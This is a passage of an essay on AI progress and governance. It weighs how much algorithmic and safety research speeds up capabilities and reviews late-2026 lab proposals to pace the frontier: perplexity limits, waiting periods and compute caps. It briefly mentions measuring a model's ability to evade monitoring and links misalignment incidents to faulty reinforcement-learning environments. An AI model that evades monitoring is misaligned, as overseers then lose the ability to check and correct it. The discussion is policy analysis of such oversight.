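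Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability, although computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" allows for the largest models to have used more.

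This affects the cost of conflation because safety teams don't build chip factories but do invent training methods. Suppose that training computation grows fourfold a year on top of Ho's sixfold gain in efficiency. Together they make 24-fold growth in effective computation, and algorithms account for

ln 6 / ln 24 ≈ 56%

of it on a logarithmic scale. If safety staff supply 1.7% of algorithmic research and none of the hardware, they supply about 1% of total progress. If algorithms accounted for 90%, the same staff would supply about 1.5%.

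By the same numbers, a spillover that makes training 20% more efficient saves about three weeks when effective computation grows 24-fold a year. It would save more than five weeks if computing power stopped growing and only algorithms improved. If algorithms improved faster while computing power kept growing, it would save less than three weeks, because the field would need less time to make up for a missing idea.

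Ideas are also harder to contain than chips, because a government can count data centres but anyone can freely copy a published training method. On LessWrong, backslashN worried that Kaplan's figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵.

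Measured rates of algorithmic progress need careful interpretation because part of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a design called Mixture of Experts improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A safety team therefore can't rule out a spillover into capabilities by testing its method on a small model. RLHF, for example, made Anthropic's small models worse and its large ones better.

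### When AI could automate research

How much a lost month matters also depends on how much time is left, and forecasts of that vary enormously. The combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The previous year's survey had put the 50% date at 2060. Most of AE Studio's respondents did not expect AGI before 2029, though they thought their colleagues did.

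People at the labs expect automated research much sooner. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI's internal goals were an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might not meet them. A company has reason to make such targets ambitious. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without human help or understanding, but that it might be able to "in the near future".

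The 2022 and 2023 forecasts differ by 13 years, about forty times Habryka's highest estimate of the time lost because of ChatGPT. Nobody will be able to confirm an estimate of a few weeks by checking when AGI arrives, though losing those weeks could still do harm.

### Proposals to add time

In late 2026, the heads of the leading labs began to propose slowing down. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capability had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. This is close to the argument for a longer time margin, although his company had spent years defending work at the frontier.

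OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that labs should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He suggested that each lab could adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's own figures, though he admitted they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress.

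On 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That goes too far if the safeguards are binding, but the statement gives no number for the first limit.

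Kaplan's reply came on 4 December. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but gave three reasons why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the details:

- Perplexity comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses what it learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 did better on this measure than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit would have stopped the less capable model first.
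- A lab could change its training so that the figure looked worse while the model stayed just as capable.
- Labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

He would also track a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

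Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general ability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (error range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace, so that dangerous AI otherwise four years away would be nearly eight years away.

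Neither company's limits distinguish safety work from capability work. They apply to finished models, so a gain from a safety team would count like any other, which avoids arguments over how to label the work. But a limit based only on perplexity would miss gains from RLHF, the best-known spillover from alignment research, and from the rewards that produced reasoning models, because labs apply both after pretraining. Kaplan's measure of ability after training would include these gains.

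Amodei's proposal depends on distinguishing alignment research from capabilities work. He wants a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. As worded, the rule would let the lab use the new model for alignment research immediately, which could help alignment catch up a little with every generation. But someone would have to decide whether an agent that designs better reward models is doing alignment research or improving the next model, and a lab in a hurry would have a reason to call it alignment research.

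In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers limits on the computing power that labs use for research. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Tadepalli also thinks the role of research computing in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason for such limits. Limiting all research computing would avoid the need to label work as safety or capability, but it would slow large alignment experiments too. Exempting safety research would protect those experiments but require that labelling.

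Lifland has modelled how long Amodei's measures would delay two AI milestones, and his estimates are medians of wide ranges. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement in models, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has so far promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout.

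Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's main reasons, quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), were to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Lifland estimates this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his model makes the figure slightly too low. Research continues during the postponement, so the lab still makes most of the progress it otherwise would have.

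On these figures, the six-week postponement recovers about as much time as Christiano thinks was lost to his early work. The 60-to-90-day wait would recover roughly the low end of Habryka's estimate of the time lost to ChatGPT before AI research becomes fully automated.

Whether that is enough depends on how much longer alignment will take, which nobody has a good way to estimate. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes stopping or pausing development. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough for researchers to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He therefore wants many years of delay, and if he is right, a delay of two months would change very little. He thinks the longer delay would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter.
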